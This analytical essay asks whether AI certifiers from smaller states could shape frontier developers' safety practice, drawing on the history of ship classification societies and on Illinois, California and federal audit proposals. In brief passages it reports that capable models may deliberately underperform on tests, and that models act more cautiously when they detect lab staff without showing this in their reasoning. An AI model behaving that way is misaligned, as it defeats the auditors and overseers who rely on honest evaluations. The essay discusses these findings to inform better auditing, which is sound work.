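# Can third-party certifiers from smaller states steer frontier AI safety practice?

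## What certifiers do, and the argument to be tested

In third-party certification, an organisation separate from both the maker and the buyer examines a product or company and states whether it meets a safety standard. Shipping depends on certification by private bodies called classification societies, such as Norway's DNV, which write technical rules for ships, survey ships against them and certify those that pass. The National Academies' *Classification Societies* notes that these bodies fund themselves through the fees they charge for this work.

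The makers of the most capable AI systems now face calls for something similar. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to MLex (2026). In September, California's governor signed two laws that CIO Dive describes as a framework for independent evaluation. Nearly all the companies concerned are American or Chinese, so a certifier in Oslo or Singapore would be trying to change how foreign companies handle safety, mostly under foreign law. Whether it could succeed depends on at least five separate conditions, and explaining them requires defining some terms first.

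### Who builds frontier AI, and what outsiders can see

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, combines benchmark results into a single index of capability. By that index every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, with Chinese models seven months behind on average, and never less than four or more than fourteen. Counting models gives a similar picture. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. (The web edition, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, has 59 and 35 for the two leaders. The list is a hand-picked one, so the gap matters more than the exact figures.)

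Outsiders learn little about how these models are made. Stanford HAI found that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without their training code, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the training data for several of their largest systems. More disclosure would solve only part of the problem. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that some models run only inside the company that made them, and that developers have good reason to withhold some information, such as how a model might help someone build a biological weapon. They add that a capable model may deliberately do badly on a test.

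An outsider may not see a model's ordinary behaviour, even if anyone can use the model. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that the models answered more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do.

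*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety policies published by twelve companies. On plans for assuring that AI systems stay under human control, OpenAI scored highest, at 30%, and nine companies scored 10% or less. None gave evidence that its measures would meet its own thresholds. A low score could reflect poor practice or merely a terse document, and a reader can't tell which from the document alone.

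### Five kinds of checking

The terms for checking AI have overlapping meanings. *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues' 2024 study of auditing in nine high-risk industries, uses "audit" for both exploratory tests and formal examinations. A California Assembly analysis of SB 813, one of the two new Californian laws, uses "covered audit" to mean either a check against state law or an assessment against an "advanced safety standard", which is closer to certification. The distinctions below are stricter than common usage.

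An evaluation, such as Transluce's experiment, tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. It produces a measurement, and somebody else has to decide whether the result is acceptable.

An audit uses non-public evidence to check whether a company's claims are accurate and its controls work. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, did this when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four proposed "AI Assurance Levels". They say that auditing in their full sense, which requires deep access and covers the whole company, did not yet exist at the end of 2025.

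A certifier judges whether something meets a written standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system "meets specific requirements". In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had received such a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI (Anthropic, 2025). The certificate covers the company's policies and processes, and does not establish that any particular model is safe. To certify frontier safety itself, a certifier would first need a standard, and Krywko reports that none exists even for what a rigorous AI audit involves. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, draws on interviews with experts from fields such as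 aerospace and medical devices. It finds that certification in those fields was consistently among the last parts of the system to mature.

Accreditation means that a higher body has found a certifier competent and impartial. The American accreditation body ANAB, for instance, has accredited the US firm Schellman to certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. Schellman's chief executive, Desai, thinks the frontier developers' latest promises lack this step. Desai (2026) writes in *Schellman CEO* that the White House accord of 29 September 2026 calls on AI companies to bring in outside auditors or evaluators but does not define who qualifies or what independence requires. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Her firm sells accredited assessments, so she has a commercial interest in accreditation.

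In a government inspection, officials use their own legal powers to examine a company. The nearest equivalent in frontier AI is the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that AISI cannot compel anyone to hand over a model. Politico reported that in September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days, but an inspector with a legal right of entry would not have had to depend on the companies' goodwill.

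Researchers disagree about how much of this work private bodies should do. Stein and colleagues want governments directly involved in safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's internals. They would leave governance audits and tests that don't require such access largely to a supervised private market. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public oversight for nearly all of the work, because most governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts. If Stein and colleagues are right, a private certifier from abroad would mainly do the work that requires the least access to confidential information.

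### What counts as a smaller state

A smaller state is one that hosts no leading frontier developer, whatever its size or wealth. Norway, Singapore, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Israel, Canada and Japan all qualify. The term is defined this way because a government can give orders to a leading developer at home, and may want to protect it.

The United Kingdom is best treated as a borderline case, because its bargaining position resembles a smaller state's but it has more technical expertise. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's models under both the United States and the United Kingdom, but the parent company is American. The 17 days without access suggest that DeepMind's British ties give the United Kingdom little leverage in a dispute with Washington. However, AISI has technical staff and working relationships with developers that Norway or Singapore could not quickly copy.

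The European Union technically meets the definition, because its developer Mistral, in France, is some way behind the leading developers. On Epoch AI's index, Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scores about twelve points below OpenAI's o3, which came out three weeks earlier. But the EU is not a state, and its laws govern a market larger than any single member's. So each member counts as a smaller state, while the EU itself matters mainly as a body that might require certificates.

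Certifiers also operate across borders, so it can be unclear where one is based. A workable rule is that a certifier is based in the state where the people who make its final certification decisions work, provided that the owners who could replace them are there too. Under this rule, a Norwegian firm's office in California is still Norwegian if staff in Oslo make the final decisions, although American courts can reach its Californian staff and files. A US firm's subsidiary in Singapore does not count as Singaporean, because its parent can replace its managers and the US government can put pressure on the parent.

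Accreditation does not settle the matter. The accreditor is usually the national body of the country where the certificate is issued, according to ISO's *How to become a certification body*, so the Californian office might well be accredited by an American body. A certifier can also hold several accreditations, as the British certifier BSI (2026) does for ISO/IEC 42001 from American, British and Dutch bodies. These cases matter in practice for DNV (2024), which became an accredited certifier of AI management systems in December 2024 and has country websites for both the United States and Singapore.

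### Steering and its four channels

A certifier steers a developer when it causes the developer to do something about safety that the developer would not otherwise have done. Nobody can observe what the developer would have done without the certifier, so the evidence has to be indirect, such as what the developer had planned beforehand, whether a release date moved, and whether similar companies without a certifier made the same change.

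The most promising evidence so far comes from government testers. Brundage and colleagues report that AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found safety problems before release that developers then fixed. This suggests that the testers steered the developers, but to establish that, we would need to know that the developers' own staff had missed those problems or meant to leave them unfixed.

Much useful work fails the test. Scoring twelve companies' safety policies describes practice, and steers it only if a company rewrites its policy as a result. Anthropic presented its ISO certificate as validation of a framework it already had in place, so the certifier seems to have approved existing practice rather than steered it, except for any parts the company built in order to pass. The new state laws raise the same difficulty. According to MLex, OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois law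 and the two Californian ones, and audits that these two developers asked for may change their competitors' practice more than their own.

The test can also miss real influence. A developer that expects a review may fix its weak points beforehand, so the certifier finds nothing and looks like a rubber stamp. And not every change is an improvement. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

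Certifiers could steer developers through four channels. The simplest is withholding a certificate, which hurts a developer exactly as much as losing the sales, insurance or permits that depend on it.

A certifier can also write rules that others adopt. DNV has drawn up principles for trustworthy AI from its experience in shipping and energy. AISI is not a certifier, but its work has been widely adopted. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them American, use Inspect, its free testing software. Spreading rules and tools this way doesn't require a developer's consent, but their adoption by other testers does not by itself change what developers do.

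The third channel is publishing findings, and its influence depends on the terms of publication. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with a right to publish. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that reserving any right to redact in a first proposal already loses the game.

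The last channel is the price of insurance or capital. Some insurers exclude harm from AI because they cannot estimate it. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to provide the missing data, which could let insurers offer better terms to developers that pass and to businesses that build on audited models. There is a precedent in American car insurance, where insurers pay for crashes and so fund an institute that rates cars. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that the institute rates cars honestly because the insurers' own money depends on the ratings.

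### The argument in five premises

The case that a certifier from a smaller state could steer a frontier developer comes down to this:

1. Someone the developer needs, such as a regulator, a large customer, an insurer or an investor, demands the certificate.
2. The certifier stays independent of the developer.
3. A wrong certificate costs the certifier something.
4. The certificate counts where the developer does business.
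5. The certifier sees enough to judge.

If all five hold, the developer has to satisfy an examiner that it cannot ignore, sway or easily fool, and will sometimes have to change what it does.

Without demand for the certificate, a developer can ignore a refusal. If the certifier isn't independent, the developer can get the certificate without changing anything. A certifier that loses nothing by its mistakes has little reason to pay for careful work, however honest its staff. If the certificate counts only in Norway, a developer that earns its money in America can do without it. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) is optimistic about this fourth premise, arguing that accredited certification lets regulators in quite different jurisdictions trust the same third party. And a certifier without access ends up repeating the company's own account and making it look more credible.

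The argument needs all five premises, so it is weaker than any one of them. If each premise independently had an 80% chance of holding, all five would hold about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The real premises are not independent, which can raise the chance that they all hold. For example, the Illinois law requires an audit and, according to DLA Piper (2026)'s summary, also provides for the auditor's independence and access to all necessary materials.

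A certifier can still have influence if one of the five premises fails. Withholding a certificate works only if all five hold. But published findings can embarrass a developer that nobody required to hold a certificate, as long as the certifier is independent and has had enough access. Written rules can also spread where no foreign authority recognises the certificate.

Stein and colleagues say an auditor needs independence, resources, competence and access. No premise above separately covers resources or competence, so the fifth premise, "sees enough to judge", has to include the ability to understand what one sees. Chiodo sets a high bar for that ability. In his view, an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, and any role without one goes unaudited.

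## How ship classification societies gained power over shipowners

Ship classification began as a service for insurers. In eighteenth-century London, underwriters, as insurers were known, often had to price insurance for ships they had never seen. In 1760 customers of Edward Lloyd's coffee house formed a society to collect information about ships, and in 1764 they published their first register. The Lloyd's Register Foundation, the charity that owns the society's modern successor, lists underwriters, brokers, shipowners and merchants among the members. *Classification societies – What, why and how?* (2022), an information paper from the leading societies' association, the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), credits only insurers.

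The early registers graded each hull A, E, I, O or U, and each ship's equipment good, middling or bad. Numbers later replaced the equipment grades, which is where the expression "A1" comes from. A poor grade could make insurance more expensive or lead a merchant to choose another ship, but it could not keep a ship in port. The registers therefore had power over owners only as far as insurers and merchants relied on them.

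Owners soon objected to the grades. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Lloyd's Register Of Shipping*, the society adopted a method in 1797 that favoured ships built in London, and in 1799 a rival group, mostly shipowners, published its own book. Neither book found enough subscribers, and the contest nearly bankrupted both, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *19th century Register Books*. The two merged in 1834 after an inquiry that Rushen's *John Marshall and Lloyd's Register of Shipping* credits to the shipowner John Marshall. Historians know little about how either side operated because most of the early records have vanished, reputedly in a fire in 1838 (Lloyd's Register Foundation, 2025). But the split shows how weak the first register was, since owners who disliked their grades could start another book and nobody had the authority to decide which one counted.

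The merged society, Lloyd's Register of British and Foreign Shipping, published rules for building and surveying ships in 1834. It refused to carry over old grades, so an owner who wanted a full entry had to submit the ship to a new survey. From 1839 the society dropped every ship that it had not surveyed since the merger. Owners evidently thought a listing worth having. The University of Glasgow's *Lloyd's Register of Shipping* reports 63 surveyors in the first year and 15,000 vessels surveyed by 1840. Jones (2023), in *Local knowledge, global change*, finds that by the 1830s steamships could not legally take on passengers without certification from the society's surveyors.

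On the Continent, too, the demand came from people who lost money when ships sank. Storms in the winter of 1821 caused some 2,000 shipwrecks and bankrupted most of the insurers exposed to them, according to Bureau Veritas' *Our history*. Two underwriters and an insurance broker founded Bureau Veritas in Antwerp in 1828 to supply the surviving insurers and their new competitors with information. It moved to Paris four years later.

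Norway's insurers were mutual clubs, in which shipowners insured one another. The Norwegian Hull Club, which descends from these clubs, traces the first of them to 1837. A club whose members all lived in one port could judge their ships from personal knowledge, but this stopped working as the fleet grew and insurance became national. The clubs adopted common building rules in the late 1850s, and in 1864 they founded Det Norske Veritas, now DNV, to provide "reliable and uniform classification and taxation [valuation] of Norwegian ships", according to DNV's *Our history*. A member of a mutual club helps pay for the loss when another member's ship sinks, so Norwegian owners had a reason to want each other's ships inspected. Frontier AI developers don't insure one another and have no comparable stake in a rival's safety.

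Even with insurers' support, the societies took decades to become hard for shipowners to avoid. Lloyd's Register classed almost half of the world's seagoing ships by the 1880s, some 120 years after the first register. New technology had slowed it down. It began marking iron ships in its register in 1837 but didn't give them their own terms of class until 1854. Its caution annoyed enough people that Liverpool underwriters ran a competing register for iron vessels from 1862 to 1885. One way it handled new designs was to class an experimental ship on condition that surveyors returned every two years, so the owner could sail while the society learned how the design held up.

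### How a ship gets and keeps class

When an owner wants class for a new ship, the society first checks the design plans against its published rules, before the yard cuts any steel. Its surveyors then go to the shipyard to check that the builders follow the approved plans, visit the factories that make the steel, engine and generators, and witness the sea trials. If they are satisfied, the society issues a class certificate. Societies have mostly dropped their old scale of grades, so a ship today is either in class or out of it, although an owner can pay for extra notations showing that the ship exceeds the basic rules.

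The certificate lasts five years, and the ship has to pass further surveys to keep it. An annual survey takes between a few hours and a few days, and a more thorough one takes place about halfway through the five years. The renewal survey at the end can take several weeks, usually with the ship out of the water, and surveyors use ultrasound to measure how much the steel has thinned. The checks get stricter as the ship ages.

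Surveyors inspect only a sample of each ship, guided by experience of where ships of that type and age corrode or crack. Between surveys, the society depends on the owner to report damage. The certificate confirms only that the ship met the society's rules at the time of the survey, and IACS's information paper warns against treating it as a warranty of safety or seaworthiness.

When a surveyor finds a defect, the society normally sets a "condition of class", which requires the owner to complete a repair or a further survey by a given date. If the owner complies, the ship stays in class. Societies probably steer owners mostly through these conditions. For example, an owner replaces a corroded plate this year because a surveyor insisted, and no outsider hears about it. Counting withdrawn certificates would therefore understate what the societies achieve.

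If an owner misses the deadline for a periodic survey, the ship's class is suspended automatically. For example, if a certificate's anniversary is 15 April, the annual survey can take place from 16 January to 15 July. If it isn't finished by then, the ship is out of class until a surveyor has completed the work. The society withdraws class altogether once a suspension has lasted more than six months.

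This timetable suits steel, which corrodes at a fairly predictable rate. A frontier developer can release several models within a year and change each one's behavior after release, so an annual visit would miss most of the important changes. The condition of class is the more useful precedent because it gives an examiner an option between approving a product and condemning it.

### What an owner loses with class

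When a society suspends a ship's class, it tells the owner and the flag state, which is the country where the ship is registered and whose law applies aboard. It also publishes the decision and tells insurers if they ask. The serious harm to the owner comes from how others respond.

An owner whose ship loses its class usually loses the insurance first. Under the standard London hull clauses of 1995, cover ends automatically when a ship loses its class, unless the insurer agrees otherwise. If the ship is at sea, cover continues until the next port. Banks that lend against ships commonly require the borrower to keep the ship insured and in class, so a suspension of class can put the owner in breach of the loan. Charterers, who hire ships to carry cargo, usually write a similar promise into the contract. An owner who misses one survey can therefore lose the insurance, the loan and the customer,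 although the insurer, bank and charterer can each waive their rights.

When a society suspends or withdraws a ship's class, the flag state generally invalidates the safety certificates that cover the ship's construction and equipment. Inspectors in foreign ports can detain a ship that lacks these certificates. Insurance Journal (2022) describes class certification as essential for getting insurance and entering ports.

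That legal consequence exists because governments delegated much of their inspection work to the societies. International law makes each flag state responsible for the safety of its ships wherever they are. Many flag states lack the engineers to do this, and few could keep inspectors in every major port, but the societies already had both. SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, lets a flag state authorise a society, then called a recognised organisation, to carry out legally required surveys on its behalf. In most cases the society can order repairs and cancel the government's certificate if the owner refuses.

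SOLAS goes further for a ship's structure and machinery, which must meet the rules of a recognised society or equally safe national standards. A private body's rules therefore have legal force, and a single survey often counts for both class and the law. According to IACS, roughly 100 governments have found that its members meet the international requirements for this work.

Insurers paid attention to a ship's class long before most governments relied on it, and by the time governments delegated work to the classification societies, the societies had rules, staff and a record of results. The new American AI audit laws reverse this order, with legislators creating demand for audits before a settled standard or an established profession exists. Legal demand can arrive much faster than commercial demand did in shipping, but there is less reason to expect the certifiers to be good when it arrives.

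### IACS and the world fleet

Shipowners can choose among more than 50 organisations that offer some form of classification. An owner who dislikes one society's demands may look for a less strict one, so the leading societies have long had a reason to agree on minimum rules. Governments also pushed for common standards. A 1930 international convention on how heavily ships may be loaded recommended that the societies make their strength standards as uniform as possible. Seven societies formed the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) in 1968.

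The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) leaves the classing of ships to its members and sets minimum technical requirements, which they must build into their own rules and may exceed. A member can opt out of a requirement if it gives technical reasons, except for the common structural rules for oil tankers and bulk carriers, which have bound every member since 2006. Members must also pass audits of their quality systems. IACS advises the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, and is the only non-governmental body with observer status there that also develops and applies rules.

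IACS's *Annual Review 2024* (2025) reports 85 new or revised resolutions and recommendations in one year, and 77 submissions to the IMO. But IACS's private rule-making has limits. On ammonia fuel, it moved faster than governments at the IMO and then gave way to them. In January 2024 it adopted safety requirements for ships that burn ammonia. It withdrew them in November, before they took effect, mainly because they differed from draft IMO guidelines and might have confused the industry.

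At the end of 2024, the twelve members of IACS classed 57,283 of the world's 73,148 seagoing merchant ships of 100 gross tons or more. That is 78% of the ships but 94% of their deadweight, the weight a ship can carry. The table shows each member's share of the members' combined total, which counts a ship twice if two societies class it.

| Society | Home country | Deadweight classed, 2024 (million tons) | Share |
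|---|---|---|---|
| ClassNK | Japan | 441.7 | 18.6% |
| ABS | United States | 427.3 | 18.0% |
| Lloyd's Register | United Kingdom | 383.9 | 16.2% |
| DNV | Norway | 370.3 | 15.6% |
| China Classification Society | China | 250.2 | 10.5% |
| Bureau Veritas | France | 215.7 | 9.1% |
| Korean Register | South Korea | 126.9 | 5.3% |
| RINA | Italy | 100.8 | 4.2% |
| Four others | India, Poland, Croatia, Türkiye | 58.0 | 2.4% |

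DNV does better by gross tonnage, which measures a ship's internal volume. It led the world until ABS overtook it in 2025, according to Lloyd's List's *Top 10 classification societies 2025* (2025). ABS says its fleet totaled 312 million gross tons at the end of that year.

Societies from smaller states hold 71% of the deadweight, or 55% without the United Kingdom. These figures are misleading for a certifier in Oslo or Singapore because they include societies from Japan and South Korea. Neither country has a leading AI developer, but both are among the largest shipbuilders, so their societies are in a position more like that of an American AI auditor. The better comparison is with the two societies from countries of only a few million people, DNV and the Croatian Register of Shipping. The Croatian one has about 0.1% of the total.

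### Why foreign owners chose a Norwegian society

DNV's success is unusual. At least four things contributed to it, and AI certifiers in smaller states could copy some more easily than others.

DNV started with a large home market. Norwegian shipping was growing fast in the 1860s, and by about 1880 Norway had the world's third-largest merchant fleet. DNV could learn its trade on hundreds of ships whose owners spoke its language and belonged to the clubs that had founded it. Smaller states, by definition, have no comparable home market in AI, so a Norwegian certifier of frontier models would have to win its first serious client abroad, without a track record.

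Insurers also backed it from the start, because they needed its judgements to price their own risks. Ships were well suited to pricing because they had a known value and enough of them sank every year to show which kinds were dangerous. Frontier models have not produced a comparable record of losses, so an insurer that paid for AI audits today would have less evidence of their value than the Norwegian clubs had for ship inspections.

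Neither advantage explains why a Greek or American owner would go to Oslo for classification. Technical competence must be part of the reason. IACS's information paper says that societies base their rules on research and long experience with many types of ship, and an owner planning an unusual vessel has good reason to choose a society that understands it. DNV still competes on technical expertise. Its 2025 forecast for the industry examined carbon capture aboard ships and estimated that fitting it to large vessels could cut the world fleet's emissions by nearly 9%.

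Research is the advantage a smaller state could most plausibly copy, since a government can fund it without a domestic AI industry. Britain's AI Security Institute got its testing software into use abroad within a few years. But the societies also learned from their failures, because surveyors saw which hulls cracked and the societies changed their rules accordingly. An AI certifier could learn in the same way only if developers shared their incidents.

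Foreign offices mattered because a ship has to be surveyed wherever it is. Lloyd's Register had surveyors living in New York, Quebec, Shanghai and Hong Kong by the 1860s and 1870s. Jones shows that even posts within Britain were hard to control from London. The society often hired local men, one of whom kept running a coal business in Portsmouth alongside his surveys, and head office worried about whether they would be impartial. It phased out such part-time appointments and watched its surveyors more closely. An AI certifier can easily open an office in San Francisco, but keeping that office's judgement independent of the city's main industry is harder.

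DNV owes some of its size to a merger. DNV's *Builder of trust for 150 years* describes its rise from a minor Norwegian society to the largest in the world, a position it reached in 2013 by merging with Germanischer Lloyd, the leading German society.

A comparison with Poland suggests that good work and official acceptance are not enough alone. The Polish Register of Shipping belongs to IACS and does well in European port inspections. Paris MoU (2026), the list published by the European and Canadian authorities that coordinate those inspections, records three detentions against it in 559 inspections and places it in the top performance band with DNV. Yet it classes only 0.6% of IACS members' deadweight. It did not start early, and it lacks a large home fleet and a worldwide network, though a single comparison cannot show which of these matters most.

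DNV also has an advantage in the market for class that a foreign certifier would lack in the market for AI audits. Greek owners control the largest fleet in the world, but Greece has no society in IACS, so they have to buy class from foreign societies. These compete for Greek business, and ClassNK opened a technical centre in Piraeus in 2025. To win Greek owners, DNV only had to be better than other foreign societies. Frontier AI has no equivalent of Greece, because American developers can turn to auditors and evaluators at home. A foreign certifier would therefore have to offer them something that American ones cannot.

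### The Russian register and the shadow fleet

The strength of the system became clear on 11 March 2022, fifteen days after Russia invaded Ukraine, when the IACS council withdrew the membership of the Russian Maritime Register of Shipping with immediate effect. Maritime London's *IACS Council withdraws Russian Register's membership of IACS* (2022) reproduces the council's statement, which cites outside legal advice and sanctions in the United Kingdom, where IACS has its legal seat. The European Union had sanctioned the register days earlier, according to The Maritime Executive's *IACS Votes to Expel Russian Maritime Register* (2022). Lloyd's Register and DNV had already announced that they were winding down their Russian business.

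The register lost its IACS membership because of what its home state had done, and nobody accused it of bad surveys. In the statement *International Association of Classification Societies has taken an illegitimate decision to withdraw* (2022), it protested that the vote broke IACS's own charter and presented itself as a body devoted to safety. Inspection results support it on quality, at least for ships that called at European ports. Paris MoU (2025) records one detention against the register in 476 inspections, which put it in the top band three years after its removal.

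Good work alone does not protect a certifier from politics, because its certificates depend on other people accepting them, and governments can end that acceptance overnight. Any international association of AI certifiers would need to be legally based in some country and would have to obey that country's sanctions.

Commentators expected the removal to harm Russian shipping. Freight News' *Russian shipping association kicked out of global classification body* quotes Richard Meade of Lloyd's List, who thought it would raise the insurance risk of Russian shipping and speed the departure of Russian owners from other IACS societies. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* argued that Russian ships could no longer take over the coastal trade that foreign container lines had abandoned.

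Inspections of ships with the Russian register's certificates fell from 476 in the previous list to 146 in the 2026 list. Each list covers three years, so most of the earlier total must come from 2022, the one year that dropped out. But the European Union closed its ports to Russian-flagged ships in April 2022, which would have reduced inspections there whichever society classed the ships. The ships went elsewhere, but the figures do not show that losing IACS membership was the reason.

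Russia kept exporting oil, much of it in what journalists and officials call the shadow fleet. These are mostly old tankers that carry oil from countries under sanctions and have owners who are hard to trace. Many of them have left the leading classification societies and the large mutual insurers. They generally still carry certificates and insurance papers, because ports and buyers want to see some, but these come from societies and insurers that few others would trust.

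The shadow fleet works because an owner who loses mainstream class can find another society, a flag state that accepts its certificate, an insurer that asks few questions and a refinery that wants cheap oil. These substitutes are worse, and using them brings other disadvantages, such as restricted access to Western ports and finance, but owners accept this when the cargo is profitable enough.

Despite such escapes, most of the world's tonnage has stayed in the mainstream system. Ships outside IACS, including ordinary coastal vessels unconnected to sanctions, came to about 138 million deadweight tons in 2024, or 6% of the world total. Most owners want to trade with everyone, so the leading societies remain very hard for them to avoid.

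An AI developer that sells mainly to American and European companies would be in the same position as those owners if its customers or their insurers insisted on a particular certificate. A developer with a large protected market at home would be more like the tankers. Chinese developers could probably do without a Norwegian certificate as long as Chinese customers and regulators did not ask for one, and American developers could do the same if the US government told its agencies and courts to disregard foreign certificates.

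## Who demands an audit from a frontier AI developer

No American law yet requires a frontier developer to undergo an audit. The Illinois act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, will require one from 2028. The most demanding proposal is a bill that Congress has not passed. The first premise therefore depends on how much a developer would lose by ignoring these measures, and on what insurers and customers ask for in the meantime.

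### The Illinois audit

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires audits of "large frontier developers", which are companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, an analysis by the law firm Skadden, that each developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance with the Act and its internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

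The Act requires each developer to write and follow a safety framework that sets out how it identifies dangerous capabilities and what it does about them. Much of the audit will therefore check whether the developer has kept its own promises, and if the framework is vague, the auditor will have fewer violations to find.

The Act also requires an audit but not a favourable result. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any deviations and recommends improvements. An unfavourable report does not by itself stop the developer from releasing a model, but it gives the attorney general evidence for a lawsuit, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Skipping the audit carries the same penalties.

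The law also applies to developers outside Illinois. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), another law firm's analysis, it covers any developer whose models people in the state can use. That formally includes Chinese companies above the thresholds, though it would be difficult to collect a fine from one with no American assets.

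The law appears to have influenced developers before it took effect. On the day the Illinois House passed the bill, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to meet the requirements of Illinois, California and New York. OpenAI had endorsed the bill, so it may have wanted such a framework anyway. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the audit duty begins, which could bring auditors some work in 2027.

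The market will be small at first. Only a handful of models exceeded the computing threshold in July 2026, according to Crowell & Moring, which cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. There will be fewer audits than models, because the law requires one a year for each company and exempts companies with lower revenue. A certifier in Oslo would compete with American firms for perhaps a dozen clients.

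### California's voluntary system

California's two laws of 9 September 2026 regulate auditors but do not require developers to use them. The first, SB 813, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by 1 January 2028 how it will designate "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), meaning auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the statute's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no one has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or operate AI in California.

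To encourage developers to take part, the bill as introduced in 2025 offered them some protection from lawsuits if a designated body had certified their models. Legislators dropped that protection, and under the final text an audit is merely relevant evidence in court. The signed law also defines a covered audit as a check on the controls needed to comply with state law, and omits the alternative of an "advanced safety standard" described in the earlier Assembly analysis.

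These changes may have made the bill easier to pass. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that the state Senate approved an earlier version by 31 votes to 7 in January and accepted the final one by 39 to 0 in August. But a developer now has little reason to seek an audit under SB 813 unless a customer or insurer asks for one or another law requires it.

The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer it to the attorney general. Foreign certifiers would have to register too. The law exempts licensed accountants who meet certain conditions from some of its requirements, which may help the large accounting firms enter the market.

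A 2025 California law, SB 53, already requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the power to verify their claims. It concludes that California will have to strengthen its system for evaluating models. SB 813 could supply qualified auditors for this, but another law would have to require developers to use them.

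Virginia's legislature has so far only ordered a study of how the state might license IVOs. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027. The coalition campaigns for such laws, so its forecast may be optimistic.

### The federal bill

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill introduced by Republican Jay Obernolte, would go much further than Illinois. It would set two main levels of duty, both based on a company's finances over the previous 36 months.

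The bill would require a company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending to undergo a yearly audit of its compliance with its own safety framework. Because the revenue threshold is low, a well-funded laboratory with few customers could fall under this bill but not the Illinois law. The first audit would be due a year after the bill became law or 90 days after the company first qualified, whichever was later.

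Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending would also have to retain a federally licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate, which is closer to what a certifier does. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The IVO would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.

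The bill would also require an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and breaking the audit and IVO rules $1 million a day.

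This is the nearest equivalent in American AI policy to suspending a ship's class, although a politician would make the decision, and only in an emergency. A developer that neglected routine tests would face fines and a critical report but could keep selling its model.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to committee on 23 July and that it was still pending there in early September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven other AI measures cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill in September, the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment.

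OpenAI may prefer a federal law partly because developers would answer to one system instead of three. The bill would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and Trahan's summary names the Illinois, California and New York laws as its targets. If Congress kept this ban but removed the federal audit during negotiations, the United States would have no mandatory audit.

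Even a bill passed in January 2027 might not produce a compulsory IVO assessment until the middle of 2028 or later. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write licensing rules and would then have to license a first IVO with capacity to take a client. The largest developers would have up to a year after that to hire one.

### The White House accord and the European code

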